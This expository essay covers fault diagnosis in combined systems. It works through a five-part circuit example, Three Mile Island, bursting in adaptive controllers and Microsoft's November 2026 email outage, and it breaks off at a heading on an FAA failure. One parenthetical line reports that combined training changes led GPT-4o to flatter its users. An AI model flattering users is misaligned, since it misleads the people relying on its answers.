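# Finding the cause of failures in systems that combine AI with other components

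## What diagnosis requires and how interaction gets in its way

Fault diagnosis means finding out which parts of a system account for its misbehaviour. Diagnosticians compare what the system does with what it should do, and reason back from the difference to a possible cause. This is harder when the trouble shows up far from the part that caused it, and harder still when several things had to go wrong together.

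Systems that include artificial intelligence have these difficulties, and they also contain parts whose rules nobody wrote. A driverless car combines cameras, software that picks out pedestrians in the camera images, software that plans a path, brakes, and often a person who is supposed to watch the road. The software that picks out pedestrians is usually a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values. Engineers ran it on examples and adjusted the values until its answers were mostly right. A part made this way is called a learned component. When it misses a pedestrian, there is no faulty line of code to find, and usually no document that states what it should have done with that image.

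### Faults, failures and symptoms

A failure is an event in which a system delivers something other than what it should. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) counts an AI service as failing both when users cannot reach it and when it gives them wrong text. A fault is a defect or wrong condition in some part of the system. The survey defines a fault more narrowly, as the root cause of a failure, but also notes that a system built to tolerate faults can hide one for some time. The wider sense is more useful here because it also covers defects that have done no harm yet.

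A symptom is an observable sign of a failure, such as a wrong number on a display. Diagnosis means working back from the symptoms to the fault or faults that explain them.

A flat spare tyre in a car is a latent fault, which has no visible effect until some other condition occurs. If a front tyre then bursts, the driver is stranded. Neither flat tyre alone would have stranded the driver, so this is an interaction failure, one that needs a combination of faults or conditions. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, the physician Richard Cook argues that large systems such as hospitals and power plants always run with a changing set of latent faults. Operators can remove only some of them, because of the cost and because it is hard to see in advance how a small flaw might contribute to an accident. Cook says each small failure is necessary for the catastrophe, but only the combination is sufficient.

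The usual way to decide whether a fault mattered is to check whether the failure would still have happened if that one element had been right. This is called the counterfactual test. The driver would have got home if either the front tyre or the spare had been sound, so both faults pass, and the test doesn't rank them. It can also give the wrong answer. If a torch has a dead battery and a broken bulb, replacing either one alone leaves it dark, so anyone who tries the parts one at a time will conclude that neither was to blame. Using the test requires a way to find out what would have happened, either by running the system again or by reasoning from a good model of it.

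### Three multipliers and two adders

In *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, Reiter (1987) distinguished two ways to diagnose a failure. The first draws on experience, using rules of thumb such as "when this happens, it is nearly always that part". The second, which became known as model-based diagnosis, starts from a description of how the system is put together and how each part should behave. Because it needs no record of past breakdowns, it is the relevant approach for failures that nobody has seen before.

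The standard example is a small circuit. It has five inputs, a = 3, b = 2, c = 2, d = 3 and e = 3, and five parts:

| Part | What it should do | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier M1 | X = a × c | 6 |
| Multiplier M2 | Y = b × d | 6 |
| Multiplier M3 | Z = c × e | 6 |
| Adder A1 | first output = X + Y | 12 |
| Adder A2 | second output = Y + Z | 12 |

An engineer measures the two outputs. The first reads 10 and the second reads 12. Which parts are broken?

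de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, answered with a program that looks for conflicts. A conflict set is a set of parts that cannot all be working, given what the engineer has measured. The wrong first output yields one directly. The prediction of 12 relied on M1, M2 and A1, and the reading is 10, so at least one of those three has a fault. The first conflict set is {M1, M2, A1}.

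The other conflict is harder to find because the second output looks correct. We can derive it from the measured 10 without assuming that M2 works. If M1 works, X is 6. If A1 works too, Y must be 10 − 6 = 4. If M3 works, Z is 6, and if A2 works, the second output must be 4 + 6 = 10. But the measured value is 12. These four components cannot all be working, so {M1, M3, A1, A2} is the second conflict set.

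A diagnosis has to include at least one member of each conflict set, since otherwise some contradiction would remain. A1 and M1 belong to both sets, and either can explain everything alone, if A1 adds 6 and 6 and gets 10 or if M1 puts out 4. M2 belongs only to the first set. If M2 alone were broken and put out 4, the second output would also be 10. A diagnosis that includes M2 therefore also needs a part from the second set. That part must be M3 or A2, because A1 or M1 would be a complete explanation without M2. The four minimal diagnoses, meaning sets from which no part can be dropped, are {A1}, {M1}, {M2, M3} and {M2, A2}.

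In the pair {M2, M3}, M2 outputs 4 and M3 outputs 8, when both should output 6. The errors cancel in the second adder, which outputs the correct 12. This is masking, in which one part of a system hides the effect of a fault in another. If an engineer repairs only M3, both outputs read 10, and the circuit looks worse than before. If the engineer repairs only M2, the first output becomes correct but the second rises to 14. Each repair removes a real fault, but the circuit still fails, so a counterfactual test on one part at a time would find no cause. A related dependence among learned components is called entanglement.

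The number of possible explanations grows exponentially with the number of parts. Each part is either working or broken, so n parts allow 2ⁿ sets of suspects, including the empty set, in which nothing is wrong. Five parts allow 32 sets, and twenty allow more than a million. In the example, the two readings rule out only five of the 32 sets: the empty set, {M2}, {M3}, {A2} and {M3, A2}. Each of the other 27 is one of the four minimal diagnoses or contains one. De Kleer and Williams therefore had their program track only the minimal sets.

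To get further, the engineer has to measure something inside the circuit. The best place is X, the value between M1 and A1, since no other measurement separates the two explanations that need only one fault. (Measuring Y would not help there. It should be 6 whether A1 or M1 is the broken part.)

| Value measured at X | Minimal diagnoses that remain | Sets left out of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | {M1} | 16 |
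| 6 | {A1}, {M2, M3}, {M2, A2} | 22 |
| anything else | {M1, A1}, {M1, M2, M3}, {M1, M2, A2} | 11 |

The count in the last column understates the gain, because the sets are not equally probable. If each part fails independently one time in a hundred, any given single fault is 99 times as probable as any given pair. de Kleer and Williams used such probabilities in a program that chooses which measurement to make. It calculates the expected entropy after each candidate measurement and picks the measurement for which this is lowest. Entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th set of suspects. It is high when many explanations are about equally likely and low when one is much more likely than the rest. The calculation assumes that parts fail independently. If one event can damage two parts at once, pairs of faults are no longer rare and the ranking is wrong.

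A correct reading, however, does not prove that a component is free of faults. If X reads 6, M1 has worked correctly with these inputs but may still fail with others. De Kleer and Williams give the example of an inverter, a part that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, whose output is stuck at 1. As long as its input is 0, its output is correct and the fault cannot be detected.

Reiter put the whole procedure into logic. Write AB(c) for "part c is abnormal", SD for the description of the system and OBS for the observations. A diagnosis is then a minimal set Δ of parts such that

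SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(c) : c is a part outside Δ}

contains no contradiction. In words: assume that every part outside Δ works, add everything known about the system and everything observed, and check that it all fits together. Reiter proved that the sets which meet this condition are exactly the minimal ones that share a member with every conflict set, which is how the four diagnoses came out above.

The method needs a correct SD, but it doesn't need a list of the ways a multiplier can break. SD describes what each part does when it works (e.g. a normal multiplier outputs the product of its inputs) and how the parts connect (e.g. the output of M2 goes to both adders). The method therefore assumes that every part has an exact specification and that the engineer knows all the connections.

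### Parts without an exact specification

Yu and colleagues write that developers put the decision logic of ordinary software into the source code, while in AI systems a neural network derives that logic from data. Source code can at least show what somebody intended. A trained network comes with something weaker, typically the share of test examples it answered correctly.

The five-part circuit shows how diagnosis changes when a component's specification is a score. Suppose that M2 is a learned component that multiplies correctly 98 times out of 100. A wrong product from M2 no longer contradicts its specification, which allows for some wrong products. The prediction that the first output must be 12 therefore no longer follows, and the conflict set {M1, M2, A1} disappears. The other conflict set remains because its derivation never used M2. The minimal diagnoses become {A1}, {M1}, {M3} and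 {A2}. M2 is no longer in any of them, and M3 and A2, which earlier appeared only together with M2, are now each a diagnosis on their own. These changes come entirely from the less precise specification of M2, since the circuit and the readings are the same as before.

An investigator can respond by reasoning with probabilities instead of contradictions, but an AI component's score is a poor guide to how it handles one particular input. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, point out that nobody has characterised such components over the whole range of inputs they might receive. Image classifiers that do well on their test data can fail on a picture after a single pixel is changed. Training with random noise, a common way to make a system more robust, can leave catastrophic failures that appear only after the system is in use. A person can look at an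 image afterwards and say what the right label was, but this checks only one output of one component, and it works only when a person can recognise the right answer.

### Connections that are missing from the model

Engineers frequently leave connections out of a model, often for good reasons. *Diagnosis with Incomplete Models* (Kuhn and de Kleer, 2010) mentions cars whose diagnostic systems can detect a dead headlamp bulb but do not model the cable, because cables rarely break. When a cable does break, the system flags the parts at either end. A mechanic tests both, finds that they work, and has no other candidates to check.

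Kuhn and de Kleer work through a harder case with three parts. Gates A and B each output 1 if both their inputs are 1. A's output goes to B, and B's output goes to an inverter, C. When every outside input is 1, A and B should output 1 and C should output 0, but the circuit outputs 1. An engineer then tests each part separately, and all three pass. If all three parts are sound and the drawing is complete, the circuit must output 0. No set of suspect parts removes this contradiction, so the standard method stops without an answer.

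One possible explanation is that A and C each pass on their signal slightly late, within the tolerance their specifications allow, but the combined delay is too long for the circuit. The system then fails even though every part meets its specification. Kuhn and de Kleer's other illustration is a packing line for chocolate bars, in which one machine leaves a tiny rip in the wrapper that no customer would mind, and the next has a small protrusion that sometimes catches on the rip and destroys the bar. They also cite the Mars Polar Lander, which was lost while landing. Its leg most likely jolted a touch sensor as it unfolded, the software registered the spike in the signal as a landing, and the craft shut off its engine about 40 metres above the ground.

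Their remedy is to let groups of parts be at fault as well as single parts, so that "A and C together" can be a suspect even when neither is a suspect alone. This requires no advance knowledge of which parts might interact, but it makes the list of suspects much longer. A circuit of five parts has 26 groups of two or more. For a system with thousands of parts, an investigator needs some other way to guess which groups to examine.

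### Three Mile Island

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, shows people making a diagnosis under these conditions. The reactor heated water, which the plant kept at about 2,155 pounds per square inch so that it would not boil. A tank called the pressurizer, which held water and steam, controlled the pressure and had a relief valve on top. The times that follow come from the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979).

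At 36 seconds past 4:00 a.m., the pumps that supplied the plant's steam generators stopped. The steam generators then removed less heat from the reactor's water, so the water grew hotter and expanded, the pressure rose, and the relief valve opened as designed. Eight seconds into the accident, the control rods dropped and stopped the chain reaction, but radioactive decay continued to produce heat. At 13 seconds, the pressure had fallen far enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, the reactor system lost about 32,000 gallons of water, more than a third of its capacity.

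The control room's indicator light for the valve showed that the signal to close had been sent, but not whether the valve had moved. The operators naturally took the light to mean that the valve was shut.

They had another reason to think that no water was escaping. The level in the pressurizer was rising, and they had learned to treat a high level there as a sign that the whole system had plenty of water. At first the level rose because pumps were adding water faster than the valve let it out. Between five and six minutes into the accident, water in the reactor itself began to turn to steam, which pushed water out of the reactor and raised the level in the pressurizer further. The instrument was accurate, but the level was now rising because the reactor was losing the water that covered its fuel.

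These two readings explain what the operators did next. They had been trained not to let the system fill up completely, because that would have made the pressure hard to control. Two minutes into the accident, the emergency pumps had come on automatically and begun to add about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. A few minutes later, the operator Edward Frederick shut down one pump and cut back the other, reducing the total flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. The crew then began to drain water off. Their diagnosis of too much water was reasonable given their two premises. In the terms of the circuit, they had counted "the valve is closed" as an observation when they had only inferred it from a command, and their model of the plant did not connect steam in the reactor with the level in the pressurizer.

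The temperature in the pipe below the relief valve should have revealed the leak, since one emergency procedure treated 200 °F as a sign of an open valve. But the relief valve or one of its neighbours had been leaking slightly for some time, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered ordinary readings of about 198 °F and sometimes a little over 200. When the temperature reached 285 °F that morning, he put it down to heat left over from when the valve had opened, so the old leak, harmless in itself, masked the new one. At 4:11 an alarm signalled water collecting at the bottom of the reactor building. By then more than 100 alarms had gone off, with no way to tell the important ones from the trivial, and the printer that logged them fell more than an hour behind. George Kunder, who ran technical support at the plant and arrived at about 4:45, told the inquiry that he had never seen a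 high level in the pressurizer together with low pressure.

The President's Commission held that falling pressure with a steady temperature should have alerted the crew to a leak, and it blamed training that had left them unprepared. One commissioner, the nuclear engineer Thomas Pigford, added that the written procedures gave no step-by-step way to identify the underlying problem from the information in the control room. The same pattern had appeared in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. A relief valve stuck open, the water level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators there also interfered with the emergency pumps. The consequences were minor because they had a backup valve closed after about 20 minutes and the plant was running at only 9 percent power. Engineers wrote warnings, but none reached the people on shift at Three Mile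 Island.

Most writing about failures of large systems now uses two terms that *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* traces to the sociologist Charles Perrow's work after the Three Mile Island accident. A complex interaction is an unplanned or hidden effect of one part of a system on another, which the people in charge cannot see or cannot understand at the time. For example, steam in the reactor raised the water level in a different tank. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow contrasts this with an assembly line, which is a linear system because a breakdown in the middle does not interact with the rest of the line in unexpected ways.

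Tight coupling means that the links between parts are so fast or so rigid that a disturbance spreads before anyone can step in. *When Accidents Are Normal* quotes Perrow as saying there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items". At Three Mile Island, the trouble spread from pumps outside the reactor building to a stuck valve inside it in 13 seconds. Coupling explains less about the next two hours, when the crew had time to close the backup valve but did not because they had the wrong diagnosis. Perrow also argued that systems with both tight coupling and complex interactions are bound to have accidents, but that is a separate dispute.

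The inquiry applied the counterfactual test several times. The accident would have remained minor if the relief valve had closed, if the operators had recognised that it was open and shut the backup, or if they had left the emergency pumps running. One serious-looking fault fails the test. Two valves on the emergency supply to the steam generators were shut when they should have been open, and nobody noticed for eight minutes, partly because a maintenance tag covered one of the two warning lights. This added to the confusion, but the inquiry found that it made no significant difference to the outcome.

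At 6:22 a.m. the operators closed the backup valve and the pressure began to rise. Their reason for closing it is uncertain. An engineer from the reactor's manufacturer had asked over the telephone whether the valve was shut. Frederick testified once that a supervisor from the next shift had suggested closing it, and another time that he and his colleagues could think of nothing else to try. They left the emergency pumps throttled for almost another hour.

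## Adaptive controllers that ran well and then burst into oscillation

In the 1980s, control engineers studied a kind of failure in which no part had broken, unlike the accident at Three Mile Island, where investigators could point to a valve that had stuck open.

A controller measures what a machine or process, called the plant, is doing and adjusts an input to keep it on target. A thermostat is a fixed controller because its rule stays the same even if the house changes. An adaptive controller uses its measurements to estimate how the plant responds and revises its rule as the estimates change. This is attractive for plants such as aircraft, which respond differently to their controls at different speeds and altitudes.

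Williams and Yampolskiy begin their history of AI failures with bursting, in which an adaptive controller works well for a long time, suddenly breaks into oscillation, and then becomes stable again. They take it as an early sign that more complex technology fails in ways that simpler technology did not. Telephone engineers encountered bursting in echo cancellers, which use an adaptive filter to remove the echo from a line. Sethares, Johnson and Rohrs (1989) describe in *Bursting in adaptive hybrids* how, on shorter circuits, long periods of successful cancellation alternated with short periods of wild oscillation.

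### Wrong estimates that fit the data

A small example shows how an error can stay hidden. Let x be the distance of a machine from its proper position and u the control input. The plant follows

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t)

with a = 1.2 and b = 1, but the controller has to estimate both numbers. Suppose it has been using the rule u = −0.7x. The next value of x is then (1.2 − 0.7)x = 0.5x, so every error halves at each step and the machine behaves well.

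These data establish only that a − 0.7b = 0.5. The true values satisfy this equation, but so do a = 0.64 and b = 0.2, since 0.64 − 0.14 = 0.5. Both pairs predict every measurement exactly, so the parameters are unidentifiable from data of this kind, however much is collected.

Now suppose the controller aims to bring x to zero in one step, using the rule u = −(a/b)x. The true values give a gain of 1.2, which would work. The wrong estimates give 0.64/0.2 = 3.2, and the real plant then multiplies x by 1.2 − 3.2 = −2 at every step. An error of 0.01 becomes −0.02, then 0.04, then −0.08, and after ten steps it is larger than 10.

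The oscillation also provides the information that was missing to determine both a and b. Under the new rule, the data satisfy a − 3.2b = −2. Subtracting this from the earlier equation gives 2.5b = 2.5, so b = 1 and a = 1.2. Without noise, one step is enough to correct the estimates. With noisy measurements, the oscillation may have to grow for a while before it can be distinguished from the noise.

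Control theorists have a name for the condition that the calm period lacked. Signals have persistent excitation if they keep varying enough to determine all the unknown parameters. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) gives the formal version. Write φ for the vector of signals that multiply the parameters, here (x, u). There must be a window length T and a number α > 0 such that, over every window of that length,

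Σ φφᵀ ≥ αI

where I is the identity matrix. This means that no combination of changes to the parameters can go unnoticed for a whole window. The rule u = −0.7x violates the condition, because raising a by 0.7 and b by 1 leaves every prediction as it was.

### How the estimates drift

In the example, a change of aim set off the oscillation. Bursting can happen without such a change, because an adaptive controller keeps adjusting its parameters even when its aim stays the same. The control theorist Brian Anderson analysed this in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985).

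*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* retells Anderson's example, which uses a plant of the same form. The controller has to hold the output y at 1. It uses the rule u = −θ₁y + θ₂ and adjusts θ₁ and θ₂ directly. With a = 1.2 and b = 1, the output follows

y(t+1) = (1.2 − θ₁)·y(t) + θ₂

Once y has settled at 1, the measurements determine only that θ₁ − θ₂ = 0.2. The two parameters can rise together without moving the resting output:

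| θ₁ | θ₂ | Resting output | Factor applied to a deviation at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.7 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 2.1 | 1.9 | 1 | −0.9 |
| 2.3 | 2.1 | 1 | −1.1 |

In the first three rows, deviations die out, but more slowly in each row. Once the factor falls below −1, each deviation is larger than the last and has the opposite sign, so the output oscillates. The oscillation makes the measurements informative again, so the parameters readjust and the output settles.

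Williams and Yampolskiy write that the controller can estimate its coefficients correctly during the oscillation. This can happen, but in Anderson's example the parameters settle at a new set of constants, which may also be wrong. The oscillation only has to last until the factor is back between −1 and 1, after which the data become uninformative again and the drift can restart.

A small disturbance is enough to make the controller's parameters drift until the system becomes unstable. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, examined the usual adjustment rule, which multiplies the tracking error by a measured signal and adds up the result over time. If the same electrical hum enters both, the product contains the square of a sine wave, which is never negative, so the sum keeps growing for as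 long as the hum lasts. Halving the disturbance only makes the failure take about four times as long, because the time to instability varies with the inverse square of the disturbance.

In one of their simulations, the target was constant and the disturbance was a steady sine wave. The output seemed to settle into a small, regular error while one parameter drifted until the controller became unstable. The simulated plant also had unmodelled dynamics, meaning behaviour that the designer's model leaves out. Here the model included the plant's slow response but left out an additional fast one. All physical systems have unmodelled dynamics, which limit how strong the feedback can become before the system goes unstable.

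Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the existing algorithms could not be used with confidence in practical designs. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, describes their counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control, but agrees that practitioners had good reason for their distrust. The simulations by Rohrs and colleagues ended in runaway instability instead of a burst that died away. Both failures follow a slow drift, which Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) noted does not occur in feedback systems with fixed parameters.

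Bursting can have causes other than weak excitation. Espana and Praly (1993) credit Anderson with suggesting that, when there are random disturbances, bursting results from reference signals that are not persistently exciting. In *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, Åström gives an example with no random disturbance and only one unknown parameter. The plant is y(t+1) = θy(t) + c + u(t), but the designer has left the constant c out of the model. With θ = 1.5, c = 0.9 and a target of 1, the estimate of θ settles at 2.4. The output then equals the target exactly, because the error in the estimate cancels the missing constant.

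The trouble arises because the model has the wrong form. Poor excitation cannot be the cause, since a constant output of 1 is enough to determine one parameter. If the estimate stayed at 2.4, the plant would multiply each deviation by 1.5 − 2.4 = −0.9, so the system would be only just stable. With Åström's other settings, the resting point becomes unstable when c rises above about 0.95. Åström's simulations of the unstable case show repeated bursts.

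### Why the cause is hard to find

Suppose an engineer tests the parts of Anderson's system after a burst. The plant responds as it always has, the estimator correctly applied its adjustment rule to the measurements, and the controller correctly computed the input from the resulting parameters. Every part passes, as the gates did in Kuhn and de Kleer's circuit, because no part's specification required the estimated parameters to be accurate.

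This is an interaction failure. It needs weak excitation, a disturbance, and adaptation that continues in spite of both. Removing any one of the three would have prevented the burst, so all three pass the counterfactual test. *Interactions Between Excitation and Unmodeled Dynamics in Adaptive Control* (1984) likewise traced such anomalies to disturbances and unmodelled dynamics acting together. (Several training changes combined in a comparable way to make GPT-4o flatter its users.)

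Wrong parameters are a latent fault that can build up while the output looks fine. *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) gives a clear example. The plant's output, y, changes at a rate equal to the control input, u, plus a disturbance. The designer wants that rate to be r − y, where r is the reference signal, so without a disturbance the right rule is u = r − y, which has a feedback coefficient of −1. The example then adds a disturbance equal to −5y, limited to a size of 0.5. While this disturbance is present, the right behaviour requires a coefficient of +4, since 4 − 5 = −1.

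The reference signal was small for 85 units of time, during which the algorithm moved the coefficient close to +4. Then the disturbance stopped and the reference rose to 1. The disturbance had been hiding the fault, and without it the feedback drove the output away from the target. If the coefficient had stayed at +4, any deviation would have grown about 55-fold in each unit of time. Tsakalis chose the disturbance to produce this result, so the simulation shows that such a failure is possible but not how common it is.

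Tsakalis also proved, for a wide class of estimation algorithms, that the worst burst does not shrink to zero as the disturbance gets smaller. The size of that burst depends on the strength of the signals and on how far the parameters can drift. An engineer who finds only a tiny disturbance in the records therefore cannot rule it out as a cause.

A long run without oscillation is also weak evidence that a controller won't burst later. Åström describes a second mechanism, in which sensor noise enters the controller's coefficients. In the simplest model, the average deviation decays to zero, but large excursions are much more common than in a normal distribution. If the noise in the coefficient is strong enough, the variance is infinite.

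The fault develops in the loop between controller and plant, so testing the controller by itself does not help. Sethares and colleagues attributed the telephone bursts to an imbalance of excitation combined with the placement of an adaptive filter inside a feedback loop. A test that plays recorded signals to the filter leaves out that loop. Rohrs and colleagues and Tsakalis reproduced the drift in simulations, which had to include the feedback loop and a disturbance and run for long enough. Williams and Yampolskiy therefore go too far in saying that the failure happens only when the controller is running the real plant, so designers had no way of predicting it.

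The burst destroys much of the evidence, because the oscillation replaces the parameter values that caused it, perhaps with good ones, before anyone inspects the controller. An investigator therefore needs a trace (the recorded sequence of inputs, outputs and actions of a system's parts) that includes the parameter values from the calm period. Even a complete trace can be ambiguous, because a steady change in the parameters could be harmful drift or the controller correctly following a change in the plant.

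### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to add excitation. In the first example, adding 0.1 to the input moves x by 0.1, while the wrong estimates predict a movement of only 0.02. This discrepancy exposes the error before it does any damage. However, the controller then keeps disturbing the plant it is supposed to hold steady. The test signal must also be strong enough compared with the disturbance. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* gives a sufficient condition of the form ε₀ > k₀·v, where ε₀ is the level of excitation, v is the largest disturbance, and k₀ depends on the design. In some uses the designer has little control over the signals. For example, a telephone company can't reasonably add test noise to its customers' calls.

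A dead zone stops adaptation whenever the error is below a threshold, so small disturbances cannot change the parameters. In Tsakalis's simulation, the disturbance was at most 0.5 and the threshold was 0.6. The bursts became considerably smaller, but the controller also stopped correcting real errors below the threshold. With a reference of 1, the tracking error peaked close to 2. The designer needs to know in advance how large the disturbance can be, and the method is no longer guaranteed to prevent bursts if the plant slowly changes.

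Designers can limit the parameter estimates to a range that they believe contains the true values, a technique called projection. This bounds the size of a burst, but a wide range still allows a large one. Tsakalis let the feedback coefficient lie between −4 and 4, which included the unstable value of 4, and large bursts continued. Narrower limits require better knowledge of the plant, but designers use an adaptive controller because they lack that knowledge.

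Tsakalis therefore tried a second estimator that narrowed the limits during operation. This reduced the bursts, and the tracking error still went to zero when there was no disturbance. The estimator requires a bound on the disturbance from the start and works only for a plant that does not change. It also got information from the bursts, so in a run that began without a large burst, it left the limits much wider.

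Leakage counteracts drift by constantly pulling the parameters towards a preset value, often zero. It also pulls correct estimates towards that value, so the controller may perform worse even when nothing is wrong. Bursting can still occur with leakage, and *Partial Excitation in Parameter Learning* (2025) cites a paper on bursts in systems that use a common form of it. *Exponentially Stable Adaptive Control Under Semi-PE Condition* (2022) explains that dead zones, projection and leakage all keep the parameters bounded despite disturbances, but without persistent excitation they do not guarantee that the estimates converge to the true values.

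These methods solved much of the original problem. Engineers can now design adaptive controllers whose signals provably stay bounded under stated conditions, but a bounded signal can still burst. In 1997 Tsakalis called bursting one of the major obstacles to practical and reliable adaptive algorithms. The MIT thesis *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* says that practically meaningful stability margins remained an open problem long after the early 1980s. It offers a solution for linear plants whose internal state can be measured.

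The same failure has since appeared in newer methods. *MHE under parametric uncertainty* (2023) examines moving horizon estimation, which fits a model to a recent window of measurements. When the input was weak compared with the noise, the parameter estimate drifted away, and the state estimate went wrong each time a stronger input arrived. The paper proposes penalising departures from a fixed initial guess, which resembles leakage.

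*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* applies the warning to neural networks. Suppose engineers train a neural-network controller extensively on one plant until it performs well, and the plant then changes unexpectedly. According to the paper, such a system is highly prone to bursting, and all of the network's weights can now drift. In 2021, the paper listed guaranteeing bounded behaviour in this situation as an open problem.

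## The outages of November 2026: combined faults and a disputed common cause

On 12 November 2026, most users of Microsoft's email service lost access to their mailboxes for almost a day. The next afternoon, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide for more than four hours. Several banks, an airline, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) also had outages around the same time, and many people suspected that all the outages had a single cause.

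Microsoft and the FAA have since explained the first two outages in some detail, and neither explanation involves a learned component. Both describe latent faults, like the wrong estimates inside an adaptive controller, but in systems that serve millions of people.

### How the Microsoft 365 outage built up

Microsoft 365 is a set of online office services that includes Teams, for chat and meetings, and Exchange Online, for email. Connections to many of these services pass through gateway servers. In July 2026, Microsoft changed the Windows software on those servers to fix an earlier problem. According to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), the company released the change in stages over several weeks and saw no trouble for more than three months.

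The change contained a defect that caused lock contention. When several processes on a computer share a resource, each one locks it during use and the others wait. If too many need the same lock at once, the queue grows faster than it clears. Constantin's *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (2026) reports that the contention used up processor time and memory on the gateway servers until the servers stopped responding. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores. Microsoft had run its load tests on weaker hardware with fewer cores, and Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) adds that the test traffic differed from the real traffic.

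Three other conditions then coincided. About 15 hours before the outage, a problem with Teams caused its traffic to switch automatically to the gateway that Exchange Online uses. Microsoft has two gateway systems of different design so that one can take over from the other, and these switches are routine. Nearly 14 percent of the gateway's server capacity was also out of service, and traffic reached its daily peak during the working day in the United States. At 16:20 UTC on 12 November, engineers received a high-priority alert about Exchange Online.

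Microsoft has given two explanations for the missing capacity. Its preliminary account attributed it to an unrelated issue from the previous day, while its *Post Incident Report* (2026), published on 20 November, attributed it to planned maintenance. The effect on the servers was the same either way. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the outage as the result of two bugs, one of them from the day before, which matches the preliminary account. If the capacity was down for maintenance, the second cause was a scheduling decision rather than a bug.

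### Why each condition alone was harmless

An example with invented numbers illustrates how the conditions combined. Suppose the gateway has 100 servers. At the daily peak, Exchange sends them 10,000 units of traffic, and Teams adds 1,500 if it moves to the gateway. A server with the defect locks up above 125 units, while one without it can handle 200.

| Situation | Load on each working server |
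|---|---|
| Daily peak, nothing else unusual | 100 |
| Peak, with Teams traffic added | 115 |
| Peak, with 14 servers out of service | 116 |
| Peak, with both | 134 |
| Night, at 70 percent of peak traffic, with both | 94 |

Only the fourth situation exceeds 125. The last row suggests why the outage could come so many hours after Teams had moved. The real limit was less sharp than in the example, because extra load only made a lock-up more likely. After the Teams switch, isolated servers in some regions had already begun to fail because of the defect, but the rest of the fleet could still carry the traffic.

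In the example, correcting any one element prevents the failure. Servers without the defect would have handled the 134 units. The defective servers would have handled the load if Teams had stayed where it was, if the 14 servers had been running, or if it had been night. All four elements therefore pass the counterfactual test, but the test does not rank them.

Microsoft nevertheless attributes the outage to the Windows defect. In the final report, the company argues that the other three conditions, even in combination, were within normal operating limits and would have caused no disruption without the defect. But the defect had also been harmless by itself for more than three months, so singling it out is a judgement about which element should have been different. That judgement is sensible for an engineer deciding what to repair, because peaks, maintenance and redirected traffic will all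 happen again.

### How the recovery system spread the failure

When a gateway server stopped responding, the traffic management system sent its users to servers that still worked. This normally masks the loss of a server, but here the other servers had the same defect, and each received more traffic as more of them failed. In the example, the load on each remaining server rises from 134 units to 135 after one server fails and to 144 after six. In the actual outage, more than 80 percent of the servers stopped responding in under two hours.

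At that point, the overload was enough to make servers fail whether or not they had the defect. With 20 of the 100 servers left in the example, each would receive 575 units, almost three times what a sound server can handle.

Microsoft divides its infrastructure into regional "capacity units" so that a failure in one should not reach the others, but the separation did not work. Microsoft attributed this to "a separate issue" in its preliminary report but did not explain it. *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026) lists the failed containment alongside the bug and the reduced capacity. The counterfactual test gives a different result for this fault. Working barriers would probably not have prevented the first servers from locking up, but they could have kept the outage regional. Users in 74 countries and territories reported problems within about an hour,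 according to *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026).

Teams could switch between the two gateways, but Office Watch quotes Microsoft as saying that Exchange Online cannot switch away from its own "for scale reasons". The links were tightly coupled in Perrow's sense, because automatic redirection spread the problem faster than engineers could identify it.

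### What the engineers saw

The symptom was high load on the servers that still worked. This could mean either that more traffic was arriving or that fewer servers were sharing it. By 19:20 UTC, three hours after the alert, Microsoft had found that traffic had not increased overall. Many servers were unexpectedly unavailable, and their share of the load was overwhelming the others.

By 22:00 UTC, engineers had restarted many servers, tried to bypass the components they suspected, and changed settings on some machines, but none of this worked. The restarted servers quickly failed again because the waiting traffic hit them as soon as they came back.

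This also makes a repair hard to test. Suppose, in the example, that an engineer removes the defect from one server and returns it to service beside the 20 that are still running. It receives 548 units, more than the 200 it can handle, and fails. The engineer may conclude that the defect was irrelevant. The engineer would see the correct repair work only if at least 58 sound servers started together or if something held back the traffic. This is the problem of the torch with a dead battery and a broken bulb, except that here the first fault caused the second.

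The age of the defect added to the delay. Engineers often look first at what changed recently, which here was the Teams switch and the missing capacity. Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive responsible for the platform, wrote that the usual ways to reverse a change quickly did not work on one from several months earlier. Engineers had to write a new update that restored the old behaviour of the Windows code. They took groups of servers offline, updated and restarted them, and gradually returned them to service (Noureen, 2026, *Microsoft Explains Causes of Microsoft 365 Outage*).

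They began installing the update at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, 15 hours after the alert. Webmail was working normally worldwide by 14:17. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) gives 16:10 as the end of the disruption, 23 hours and 50 minutes after it began. Microsoft's preliminary explanation is dated 15 November and its final one 20 November.

### The air traffic failure of 13 November

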